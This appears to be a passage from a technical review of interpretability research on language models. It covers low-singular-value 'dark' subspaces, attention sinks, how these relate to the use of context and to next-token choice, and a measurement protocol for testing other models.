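| Dataset | Qwen3-8B, unchanged | Control | Dark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unchanged | Control | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (context) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
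| ConflictQA (context) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities (memory) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports (memory) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrity (memory) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen3-8B, shuffling the dark parts makes the model much worse at following the passage and hardly affects its memory. The control has roughly the opposite effect, even though it shuffles 2,648 of the 4,096 directions. In Llama, the effect on following the passage is weaker, and neither change damages memory.

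Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a plausible name that came from neither the passage nor the model's memory. Under the dark shuffle, this name and the remembered answer became more likely by almost the same amount, so the loss of context doesn't favor the remembered answer in particular. The model seems to use the passage less and give more probability to any plausible answer.

Differences in prompt length weaken the comparison with memory, though. Each factual question is a single short sentence, while the other prompts contain a whole passage, so shuffling scrambles far more in the longer prompts. A fairer test would put an irrelevant passage of the same length before each factual question. If the answers stayed correct, the difference would have to come from the use of context, not prompt length.

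It is also unclear whether the effect is specific to the dark subspace. In layers 20–23 of Qwen3-8B, the NQ-Swap score was 0.76 after shuffling only the bottom 32 directions, 0.63 with 64, 0.37 with 128 and 0.22 with all 205, so the information seems to be spread over many directions. The controls came from the middle of the spectrum, so they don't show what happens just above the 5% cutoff. The singular values hardly change there, so the effect probably doesn't stop abruptly.

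In another experiment, Kuleshova and colleagues multiplied each token's dark part by 1 + α and the rest by 1 − α in layers 20–23, then restored the original length. Both models then followed the passage more often, though in Llama the benefit peaked at an α of about 0.2. Shrinking the dark part had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the dark part promotes the use of context, because the experiment changes only the balance within each token and doesn't mix information between tokens.

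### Why Cancedda's swaps looked harmless

Despite an apparent contradiction, these results mostly agree with Cancedda's where the two experiments measured the same thing. Cancedda swapped dark parts between texts in Llama 2 and found no sharp effect on the loss. In most layers, the swaps by Kuleshova and colleagues also left the loss on ordinary text close to normal.

The difference comes largely from averaging the loss over all tokens, which can hide a large increase on a few of them. Suppose one token in 50 depends on copying from earlier in the text, and the swap raises the loss on those tokens by 3, making the right token 20 times less likely. The average loss rises by 0.06. In Cancedda's experiments, deleting a quarter of the directions while keeping the sink raised the average loss by 0.27, so an increase of 0.06 would be easy to overlook.

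Cancedda also changed only one layer at a time, while Kuleshova and colleagues changed four in a row, and the two studies used different models. Nobody seems to have run the copying test on the Llama 2 base models, so the dark parts of ordinary tokens may matter less there. Running the test on Llama 2 13B with both one-layer and four-layer swaps would distinguish these explanations.

For now, the results from Qwen and Llama 3.1 suggest that Cancedda's original idea, that dark signals carry information over long distances, was at least partly right.

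### Could disturbed secondary sinks explain the result?

Kuleshova and colleagues protected only the first token. Wong and colleagues found that Qwen3 models can develop secondary sinks at other tokens, but found none in Llama 3.1. The damage to copying and context use was also much larger in Qwen3 than in Llama 3.1, so disturbed secondary sinks are a plausible cause.

If the vector at a secondary sink is mostly dark, the swap moves it to another token. That token's vector then points in the sink direction and loses most of its own content. The vector at the former sink keeps its very large length but now has an ordinary direction, so later blocks can hardly change it. Both effects could disrupt the model, but the disruption would not be evidence about how the model uses context.

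Several results suggest that this isn't the main explanation:

- The effect also appears in Llama 3.1, where the NQ-Swap score fell from 0.83 to 0.65 although the model has no known secondary sinks.
- Copying in Qwen3-8B already collapsed with swaps in layers 4–7, while secondary sinks mostly appear in the middle layers. This argument isn't decisive, because Wong and colleagues found in a DeepSeek model that future sinks already differ from similar tokens at layer 19, three layers before they become sinks. An early swap could therefore interfere with a sink that forms later.
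- Enlarging the dark part made both models follow the context more. If a secondary sink is almost entirely dark, enlarging its dark part leaves its direction almost unchanged. If it isn't dark, swapping dark parts should hardly disturb it in the first place. Either way, secondary sinks can't easily account for both experiments.

The appendices to the paper by Kuleshova and colleagues cover smaller subspaces, other layers and the sizes of the controls, but they contain no check for secondary sinks. One could easily do this check by finding the tokens whose state has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the first token, leaving them unchanged as well, and repeating the swaps. The copying sequences have only 128 random tokens, so they may contain no secondary sinks. If a count confirmed this, it would rule out this explanation for copying.

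Secondary sinks may still inflate the effect in Qwen3-8B, so the size of the drop is less certain than the conclusion that dark parts at ordinary tokens matter.

### Dark norm share as a hallucination detector

If the dark part reflects how much a model uses its context, a low dark norm share could indicate that an answer isn't based on the source text. Kuleshova and colleagues built a detector called DarkLens on this idea. For each generated token, it measures how much the MLP blocks change the logit lens prediction, as a sign that the model is drawing on memory. It then subtracts the dark norm share at one layer and averages the result over the answer.

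They tested the detector, DarkLens, on question answering and summarization with six models. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random unsupported answer above a random supported one, so 0.5 is chance. DarkLens scored between 0.58 and 0.77, usually as well as or better than the other methods they tested. On the question-answering dataset, it scored 0.71 to 0.77, while a simple method based on the model's own token probabilities scored 0.67 to 0.75. DarkLens is useful, but its improvement over the simple method on that dataset is small.

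The dark norm share accounts for most of the performance. For Llama 2 7B on the same dataset, the share alone scored 0.72, compared with 0.50 and 0.52 for the corresponding shares of middle and random subspaces of the same size. This is the best hint so far that the dark part of ordinary tokens reflects context use in Llama 2 as well, but it is only a correlation and comes from the chat version of the model.

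If the dark norm share rises and falls with how much the model uses context, a difference in that share between two groups of tokens, or between two kinds of text, may be unrelated to attention sinks.

### Choosing between likely tokens

Dark directions in the network's final state help determine which of the most likely next tokens the model predicts. Xu replaced the dark part of that state with its average and found that the replacement moved the logits less than a random change of the same length did, but changed the prediction several times as much. No attention block follows the final state, so a sink can't be involved in this effect.

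The reason is that the two measures weight tokens differently. Take any pair of tokens and let the gap be the difference between their logits. For small changes, Xu shows that

squared distance the logits move = (1/V) · Σ over pairs (change in gap)²

change in prediction ≈ ½ · Σ over pairs p · p′ · (change in gap)²

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p and p′ are the probabilities of the two tokens in a pair. The first formula ignores any shift that all logits share. The exact change in prediction is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old prediction to the new one. Llama 3.1 has about 8 billion pairs of tokens. The first formula weights them all equally, although in nearly every pair neither token has a real chance of coming next. The second gives almost all its weight to pairs in which both tokens are likely.

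The toy unembedding shows what this can do. In that matrix, tokens A and C have the same first coordinate and differ only in the second, dark one. Suppose the model gives A and C a probability of 49% each, and B and D 1% each. A step of length 0.1 then has these effects:

| Step along | Squared distance of logits | Change in prediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.36 | 0.0035 | 0.0098 |
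| Dark coordinate | 0.0004 | 0.00005 | 0.125 |

The step along the first coordinate moves the logits of A and C equally, so it doesn't change their relative probability. It changes the prediction only by making the unlikely tokens B and D more or less likely. The dark step moves the logits much less, but it changes the prediction 13 times as much per unit of distance the logits move.

The dark step still has a smaller total effect in this example because the dark direction is 30 times weaker than the other one. In real models the difference in strength is much smaller. In Xu's ten models, dark changes moved the logits 0.09 to 0.29 times as far as random changes, measured by squared distance, but affected the prediction 12 to 38 times as much per unit of squared distance. Their total effect on the prediction was therefore larger than that of random changes.

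Xu computed the same ratio for all 20 bands, relative to random changes, and calls the result the consequence spectrum. It stays within about a factor of two of random for most of the spectrum, rises steeply over the last few bands and is highest in the dark subspace in every model. Dividing by a small singular value doesn't cause this rise. For a step along a single direction vᵢ, the ratio is

change in prediction / squared distance = ½ · variance of uᵢ, with each token weighted by its probability

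where uᵢ is the pattern of logit changes for that direction. The singular value σᵢ cancels out. The ratio is large when the likely tokens have different values in uᵢ, whatever the size of σᵢ.

Likely tokens differ in these directions. Xu took the two most likely tokens in each text and measured the dark share of the squared length of the difference between their unembedding rows. In instruction-tuned models and early in web texts, this share was 18% to 28%. The expected share is 5% for a random direction and lower for two random tokens. Token frequency accounts for most of this. Pairs of frequent tokens had 7 to 11 times the dark share of random pairs, and the two most likely tokens had 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of the frequent pairs.

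To test whether the dark part carries the choice, Xu replaced it with the dark part from another text, whose most likely token was the first text's second most likely. In nine of the ten models, this typically moved the odds between the two tokens 15% to 54% of the way toward the other text's odds, beyond what random replacements did. The result for the tenth, Qwen3-8B, was inconclusive.

The effect on the loss varied widely between texts. In the median text, replacing the dark part with its average raised the loss about as much as a random change did. Most of the extra increase came from a tenth of the texts, and it was largest where the leading candidates differ a lot in the dark subspace. When Xu raised the softmax temperature to make the predictions less concentrated, the extra increase disappeared, as expected from the formula.

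These results also explain why, in Cancedda's experiments, deleting the last band after the final layer did more harm than deleting random directions. But they conflict with *HARP*, which reports that removing the bottom 5% of directions mostly preserves the ranking of the top tokens. When Xu repeated that removal in Llama 3.1 8B on web text, the most likely token stayed the same in only 47% of texts, compared with 68% for random changes of the same length. *HARP* used different prompts and scored text that the model itself generated, which may explain part of the disagreement.

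Entropy neurons don't explain Xu's result either, because Xu held the normalization's divisor fixed. In further tests on other texts, positions and instruction-tuned models, letting the divisor vary increased the effect on the prediction, relative to random changes, by at most 21%. The final dark part therefore influences the output directly, through the logits, and indirectly, through the length of the state.

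### Truncating the unembedding

A standard way to compress a matrix is to drop the directions with the smallest singular values, since this changes the matrix least. Xu tried this on the unembedding matrix, dropping 5%, 10% or 20% of the directions and replacing them with their average contribution.

In every model and at every size, dropping the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than dropping random ones. When 20% of the directions were dropped, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24, which is large for a language model. Xu then ranked the same directions by their expected effect on the prediction and dropped the 20% with the least effect. The loss rose by 0.07 to 0.28 less than it did with random removal. At most 27% of these directions were also among the 20% with the smallest singular values.

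Ranking directions by singular value alone is a mistake, but ranking them by their effect on the prediction isn't strictly necessary. A method that accounts for how much real states vary in each direction did even better than that ranking in most models, although it aims only to keep the logits accurate.

Cancedda proposed compressing models by dropping directions that have small singular values but play no part in the sink. Xu's results suggest another reason to keep the darkest band, at least in the unembedding, and a reason to be careful with the few bands above it. But Xu didn't retrain the models after truncation, and retraining might recover some of the loss.

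### Frequent words in text embeddings

Filtering can also be useful. Search engines and similar tools often represent a text as a single vector, called a text embedding, and compare texts by comparing these vectors. A language model's internal state can serve as an embedding, but it tends not to work very well. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to such embeddings and found that the top tokens were mostly frequent ones, such as commas and "the", whatever the text was about.

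To trace these tokens, they worked backwards from word frequencies to a state that would predict every token at its average rate. They then deleted one singular direction at a time and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. Deleting the directions with the largest and smallest singular values changed these logits the most. This fits Xu's finding that the dark subspace holds a much larger share of the difference between two frequent tokens than of the difference between two random ones.

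Their method, EmbedFilter, removes both ends and keeps the middle. It improved the average score on a standard set of embedding tasks by up to 14.1%, in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. With another prompt, they also compared different ways of removing half of that model's directions:

| Directions removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.07 |
| Both ends | 54.57 |
| Smallest singular values | 53.19 |
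| Largest singular values | 47.53 |
| Middle | 47.13 |

Removing the half of the directions with the smallest singular values gives most of the benefit. That half contains ten times as many directions as the dark subspace, which is only the bottom 5%, so the experiment doesn't show how much the dark subspace contributes. It also doesn't show that the removed directions are useless in general. Information about frequent words interferes with comparing the topics of two texts, but a model needs it to predict the next word.

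### Distinguishing a sink from a carrier of information

These other uses suggest a new explanation for an odd result in Llama 2 13B. The tokens that Cancedda selected because they received steady attention were darker than average but pointed in a different direction from BOS. Some of them may be additional sinks, but others might receive attention because later tokens retrieve information from them, and that information might be stored in their dark part.

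The best way to tell whether a token is a sink or carries information is to look at what a head adds when it attends to the token. Attending to a sink like BOS adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so applying the head's value and output matrices to the token's normalized state should give a very short vector. For a token that carries information, the vector should be about as long as for other tokens, or longer, and vary with the text.

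One can also replace the token's dark part with the average dark part of the other suspected sinks at the same layer. The token should still work as a sink, because heads need only a recognizable key and a small value from it. If it also carries information about the context, the replacement will erase that information, and the model should get worse at copying or at answering questions about the passage. The test has to use such a task because the average loss on ordinary text may hardly change whether or not the token carries this information.

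## Testing whether the result holds in other models

The claim that the Llama 2 result holds in another model could mean that the model has attention sinks, that a long and nearly fixed vector at the sink tokens produces them, or that this vector is dark. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the next. For example, no attention head uses the unembedding matrix, so replacing that matrix in a trained model might make the sink vector no longer dark but would leave every attention weight unchanged. Whether the vector is dark depends on where training put it, and a model could easily have sinks and a long vector that isn't dark.

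Coordinates found in one model can't be reused in another. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have 4,096 coordinates, but coordinate 2533 in one doesn't correspond to coordinate 2533 in the other. The sink's largest values are in different channels even in copies of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed. The dark subspace also has to be computed from each model's own weights.

Fine-tuned models are the exception, because they start from the base model's weights and normally keep its coordinates. Results from Llama 3.1 8B, its chat version and the DeepSeek model trained from it are therefore closer to one observation than to three.

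### Differences among the Llama 2 models

The sink vector differs between model sizes even within Llama 2. Cancedda found that the 70B model is the exception. Two MLPs, in layers 2 and 8 of 80, build its sink vector, which is dark for the unembedding but not for the input embedding.

Cancedda filtered MLPs one at a time, but filtering only the layer 2 MLP still lets layer 8 add its part of the vector. Each of the 70B results therefore probably understates how much the model depends on the whole vector. Measuring attention in layers 3 to 8 would show whether layer 2's part is already enough to produce a sink.

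It isn't clear why the largest model differs. One possible reason is its attention design. Its 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, while each head in the smaller models has its own set. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Many other models, including GPT-2, Gemma and the smallest Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models, can't show the 70B pattern strongly because they use one matrix as both input embedding and unembedding. A vector that is dark for the unembedding is therefore also dark for the input embedding, apart from the effect of the final normalization weights. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the Pythia models are better for testing the result because they have two separate matrices.

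The agreement on the unembedding is unlikely to be due to chance. A random direction in the 70B model would have about 4% to 6% of its squared length in the dark subspace, whereas the sink vector lies almost entirely inside it. But the agreement could come from something in the training recipe that the three models share.

### What other families show so far

The existence of sinks transfers best. Su and colleagues list them in ordinary language models, mixture-of-experts models, models that take images and vision transformers.

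The long vector is also common. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found it in all seven Llama and Qwen models they tested, and Mao and colleagues found it in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its largest values are only about 400 in Llama 3.2 1B, compared with thousands in some other models.

The models also remove the large values at different depths. Llama 2 7B cancels them in its second-to-last layer, but Llama 3 8B does so only in the last MLP block, immediately before the final normalization. No later block can correct an error there, so any remainder that isn't dark shifts the logits directly. If the vector is dark to keep it from interfering with predictions, that darkness should be at least as clear in Llama 3 8B as in Llama 2.

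Secondary sinks in Qwen models provide some further evidence that the long vector matters. Wong and colleagues found that certain MLPs in the middle layers turn these tokens' vectors toward the first token's vector. The longer the MLP's output, the more attention the token received and the more layers it remained a sink. RMSNorm removes length, but a longer output still turns the token's vector closer to the sink direction. If a token has 100 units of ordinary content, adding 300 units in the sink direction, at right angles to that content, gives a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the sink direction, and adding 1,000 gives 0.995. The longer vector also takes more layers to dilute. The evidence is a correlation, but it compares tokens within the same model.

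The evidence for darkness stops at Llama 2. There seems to be no published measurement of the first token's U-dark ratio in Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Pythia or GPT-2, although one could be sitting in an appendix somewhere. Papers on newer models tend to cite Cancedda's result without repeating it:

- Wong and colleagues mention it in their introduction and then study the direction and length of sink vectors, but not how the unembedding responds to them.
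- Kuleshova and colleagues describe it as background. Leaving the first token unchanged protects its sink whether or not the vector is dark, so their results on context don't depend on the answer, and don't provide one.
- Xu computed the dark subspace for ten models but changed only the final state at a later position, where the first token's vector plays no direct part.

This gap is surprising because the measurement takes so little compute. A BOS token attends only to itself, so it is enough to run the model on that single token, record its state after each layer and project that state onto the subspace. By comparison, Cancedda's slowest filtering runs on the 70B model took up to four hours.

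For Qwen3-8B, the weights could provide a strong hint. If the few coordinates with final normalization weights near zero are also the channels where the first token has its largest values, the sink vector is dark simply because the final normalization multiplies those values by almost zero. If they are different channels, the question stays open. Checking this only requires comparing two short lists of coordinates.

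A measurement at the first token would also cover most of the secondary sinks in that model. Wong and colleagues selected tokens whose cosine similarity with the first token was at least 0.95, which means an angle of at most 18 degrees. If the first token's dark norm share is 0.995, the share for every selected token must therefore be above 0.91.

### Retrained models where sinks and long vectors come apart

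Released models differ in too many ways to show which parts of the Llama 2 picture depend on each other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues avoided this problem by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens and then retraining it with one part of the setup changed at a time. They measured the share of heads with a sink, using Gu and colleagues' score, and the largest activation:

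| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normalization before each block) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich norm | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich norm, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Older MLP design without a gate (GeLU) | 69.3% | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Attention blocks in place of all MLPs | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
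| Head dimension 8 instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Output gate for each channel, set by the current state | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training data | 63.3% | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| No loss on the first 1,024 positions | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Sandwich norm, the extra RMSNorm at the end of each block, limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a huge value in one no longer shrinks the others. A model with DynamicTanh therefore can't use normalization to turn a few spikes into a nearly constant vector, yet it has more sinks than the original.

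Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks don't need massive activations. That is probably right, but the sandwich models are weaker evidence for it than they seem. If the other 4,095 coordinates have values of around 1, a single value of 520 still makes up 98.5% of the vector's squared length, and a value of 92 makes up 67%. After normalization, such a vector could still be much the same at every sink token. These models show only that sinks don't need values in the thousands. The DynamicTanh model is better evidence because it rules out the usual way that spikes produce a fixed vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that this model still uses the first token as a reference point, but they don't report how it recognizes that token.

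Gemma 2 is another reason for caution about sandwich norm. It also normalizes each block's output, but its first token still builds up very large values gradually over many layers. The second normalization has learned weights, which can enlarge the same channel repeatedly.

A model can also have large activations but few sinks. Removing weight decay more than triples the largest activation and lowers the share of heads with a sink, while doubling the data halves the activation and raises the share. The most extreme case is the model trained without loss on the first 1,024 positions, which has activations ten times the usual size and few sinks. In a similar run without loss on the first 2,048 positions, the largest activation was 7,193 and only 1.2% of heads had a sink. The exact shares are doubtful because the test may have included untrained positions, but a long vector at the first token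 clearly isn't proof of a sink.

The head-dimension result needs a similar qualification, because cutting the dimension from 128 to 8 while keeping 32 heads also removes most of the model's attention capacity, and perplexity rises to 11.3. With 512 heads of dimension 8, which restore the capacity, the sink share was still only 11.0%. Small heads therefore weaken sinks, but part of the drop to 4.1% with 32 heads probably comes from the lost capacity.

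Two rows are relevant to choosing which models to test. GPT-2 and Pythia use older GeLU MLPs, and the retrained model with that design has strong sinks and very large values, so there is no reason to expect the long vector only in models with gated MLPs. In the model built entirely from attention, the large values accumulate over several layers, so a search for one early MLP that writes the vector would find nothing there.

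None of these results includes a measurement of darkness. For the sandwich models, the usual procedure should work without changes. DynamicTanh is harder if it also replaces the final normalization, because there is then no fixed matrix between the residual stream and the logits. The function is

output = γ · tanh(αx) + β

and it flattens out when αx is large. A small change to a very large coordinate therefore has almost no effect on the logits, whatever the unembedding looks like. Every huge value would seem dark by that test, even though it still adds a constant to the logits. It would be better to set the coordinate to an ordinary value and measure how far the logits actually move.

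### Models with gates or learned sink scores

Some newer models don't need a sink token. Su and colleagues date systematic work on removing sinks to 2025, and some released models use output gates or learned sink scores, two of the approaches they describe.

An output gate scales a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1:

gated output = sigmoid(x W_g) ⊙ head output

Here x is the current token's state and W_g is a learned matrix. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* cites earlier work in which such a gate lowered attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and notes that Alibaba adopted the design in Qwen3-Next.

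The same paper measured the gate's effect in a model with about a billion parameters. Before rescaling, the gate let through only 4% to 5% of the squared length of the patterns examined, so it is nearly closed most of the time, as one would expect if heads often have nothing to add. After the researchers put all features on the same scale, the gate weakened sink-related patterns more than others. Patterns closely aligned with sinks kept 74% of their strength, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%.

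The paper describes sinks as spikes in the spectrum of a matrix with one row and one column per token position. A direction in this spectrum is a pattern over positions, such as "every token after the first", and has no singular value under the unembedding, so these results are not evidence about the dark subspace. The paper counts a token as a sink if it gets at least half as much attention as the most attended token. By that rule every layer has a sink, even if no token gets much attention, so the rule is no use for deciding whether a gated model still has sinks.

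A learned sink score, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, is a number b in each head that competes with the real tokens for attention:

a(t,i) = exp(s(t,i)) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(s(t,j)))

This doesn't necessarily remove sinks at real tokens, since Yang and Song still found first-token sinks to study in gpt-oss.

These models also make the usual thresholds ambiguous. Suppose b takes 40% of a head's attention and the first token takes 25%. With a threshold of 0.3, the first token isn't a sink by its share of all attention, but it is by its share of the attention that goes to real tokens, which is 42%. Both are worth reporting, because the first measures how much the head relies on the token and the second measures how much the token stands out from the others.

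A gated model with no sink and no long vector can't test the claim that sink vectors are dark, but it can serve as a control. The comparison would measure how dark the first token's state is in two models that differ only in the gate. If the state is equally dark in both, its darkness has little to do with sinks and might come from something else about the first position, such as how little context there is to predict from. If it is dark only in the model without the gate, a link to the sink becomes much more plausible. No such comparison seems to have been published, and it would be more informative than measuring another ordinary model.

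### A protocol for a new model

These steps test whether the vector exists and is dark, using only open weights and a modest amount of text. The filtering tests used on Llama 2 can then show whether the sink depends on the vector.

1. **Decide the thresholds and comparisons before looking at the results.** Xu set the main comparisons down in a dated document first. A directional result counted only if it also held in two separate blocks of 512 texts and in both halves of the set of random subspaces. That may seem strict, but there are so many possible layers, cutoffs and definitions here that one of them will probably give a striking number by accident.

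2. **Measure attention to the first token at every layer, with and without a BOS token if the model has one.** The usual exclusions apply: self-attention, the last few positions, and layers whose window hides the first token.

3. **Find the vector.** If the model has a BOS token, run it alone. If not, as in Qwen, use many texts with different first tokens and compute the cosine similarity between their first-token states at each layer. A similarity above 0.95 through the middle layers would be good evidence of a fixed vector. Record the output of every block, not just the MLPs, because several may contribute.

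4. **Compute the subspace at several cutoffs**, such as the bottom 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, with the final normalization weights folded in. In small models, the lowest cutoffs contain very few directions. Xu's 5% band has only 26 in Pythia-70M, so 1% would be about 5.

5. **Compare the vector's dark share with three baselines**: ordinary tokens at the same layer, random subspaces of the same size (Xu used eight), and the same vector with its coordinates shuffled.

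The shuffled baseline matters most for a vector with massive activations. Nearly all its length lies along one or two coordinate axes, so comparing it with a random direction, which spreads over thousands, is misleading. It is better to compare how dark those axes are with how dark other axes are. If the whole vector lay along coordinate k, its dark share of squared length would be the diagonal entry Pₖₖ of the projection matrix. For a 5% subspace, these entries always average exactly 5%, but individual ones can be much higher. The result is striking if only 4 of 4,096 axes are as dark as the sink's, but if 400 are, training could have put the spike there without favoring dark axes.

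6. **Delete the dark part of the first token's vector and check the attention, with a control that does as much to its direction.** Random subspaces are a poor control here, even after rescaling. Suppose 99% of the vector's squared length is dark. A random subspace of the same size contains only about 5%, so to make a change of equal length one has to multiply the random part by

√(0.99 / 0.05) ≈ 4.4

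before subtracting it. The result still has a cosine similarity of about 0.63 with the original vector, whereas deleting the dark part leaves a similarity of 0.1. Because RMSNorm passes on only the direction, the heads would still receive something much closer to the original in the random case, and the dark subspace would look special for that reason alone.

A fairer control would delete a subspace spanned by the sink vector's own direction and random directions, 255 of them in Llama 2 13B. If this weakens the sink as much as deleting the dark subspace does, the other dark directions probably don't contribute to the sink.

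7. **Repeat the measurement in an independently trained model.** For a BOS token, another size or random seed adds information that more text can't, and a different developer's model adds more.

Cancedda describes the vector in Llama 2 13B as almost completely dark but sets no threshold. A reasonable threshold would be 90% of the vector's squared length in the bottom 5% of directions, through most of the layers where the sink is in place. That share should also be higher than the share for nearly all ordinary tokens and nearly all shuffles. A vector that meets this threshold but has little of its squared length in the bottom 1% or 2% is dark only in a weaker sense.

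| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Sinks, a fixed vector, and a dark share above the threshold and all three baselines | The Llama 2 result holds in this model |
| Sinks and a fixed vector, but a dark share similar to that of ordinary tokens | The mechanism transfers but darkness doesn't |
| A dark share above that of ordinary tokens but typical of the shuffles | The vector is dark, but there is no sign that training favoured a dark position |
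| Sinks without a fixed vector | The model recognizes the first token in some other way, so compare keys instead |
| A fixed, dark vector without sinks | Darkness isn't specific to sinks |
| Neither sinks nor a fixed vector | The model can't test the claim about darkness |

A low dark share counts as a failure only if the measurement covers the layers where the vector is in place.
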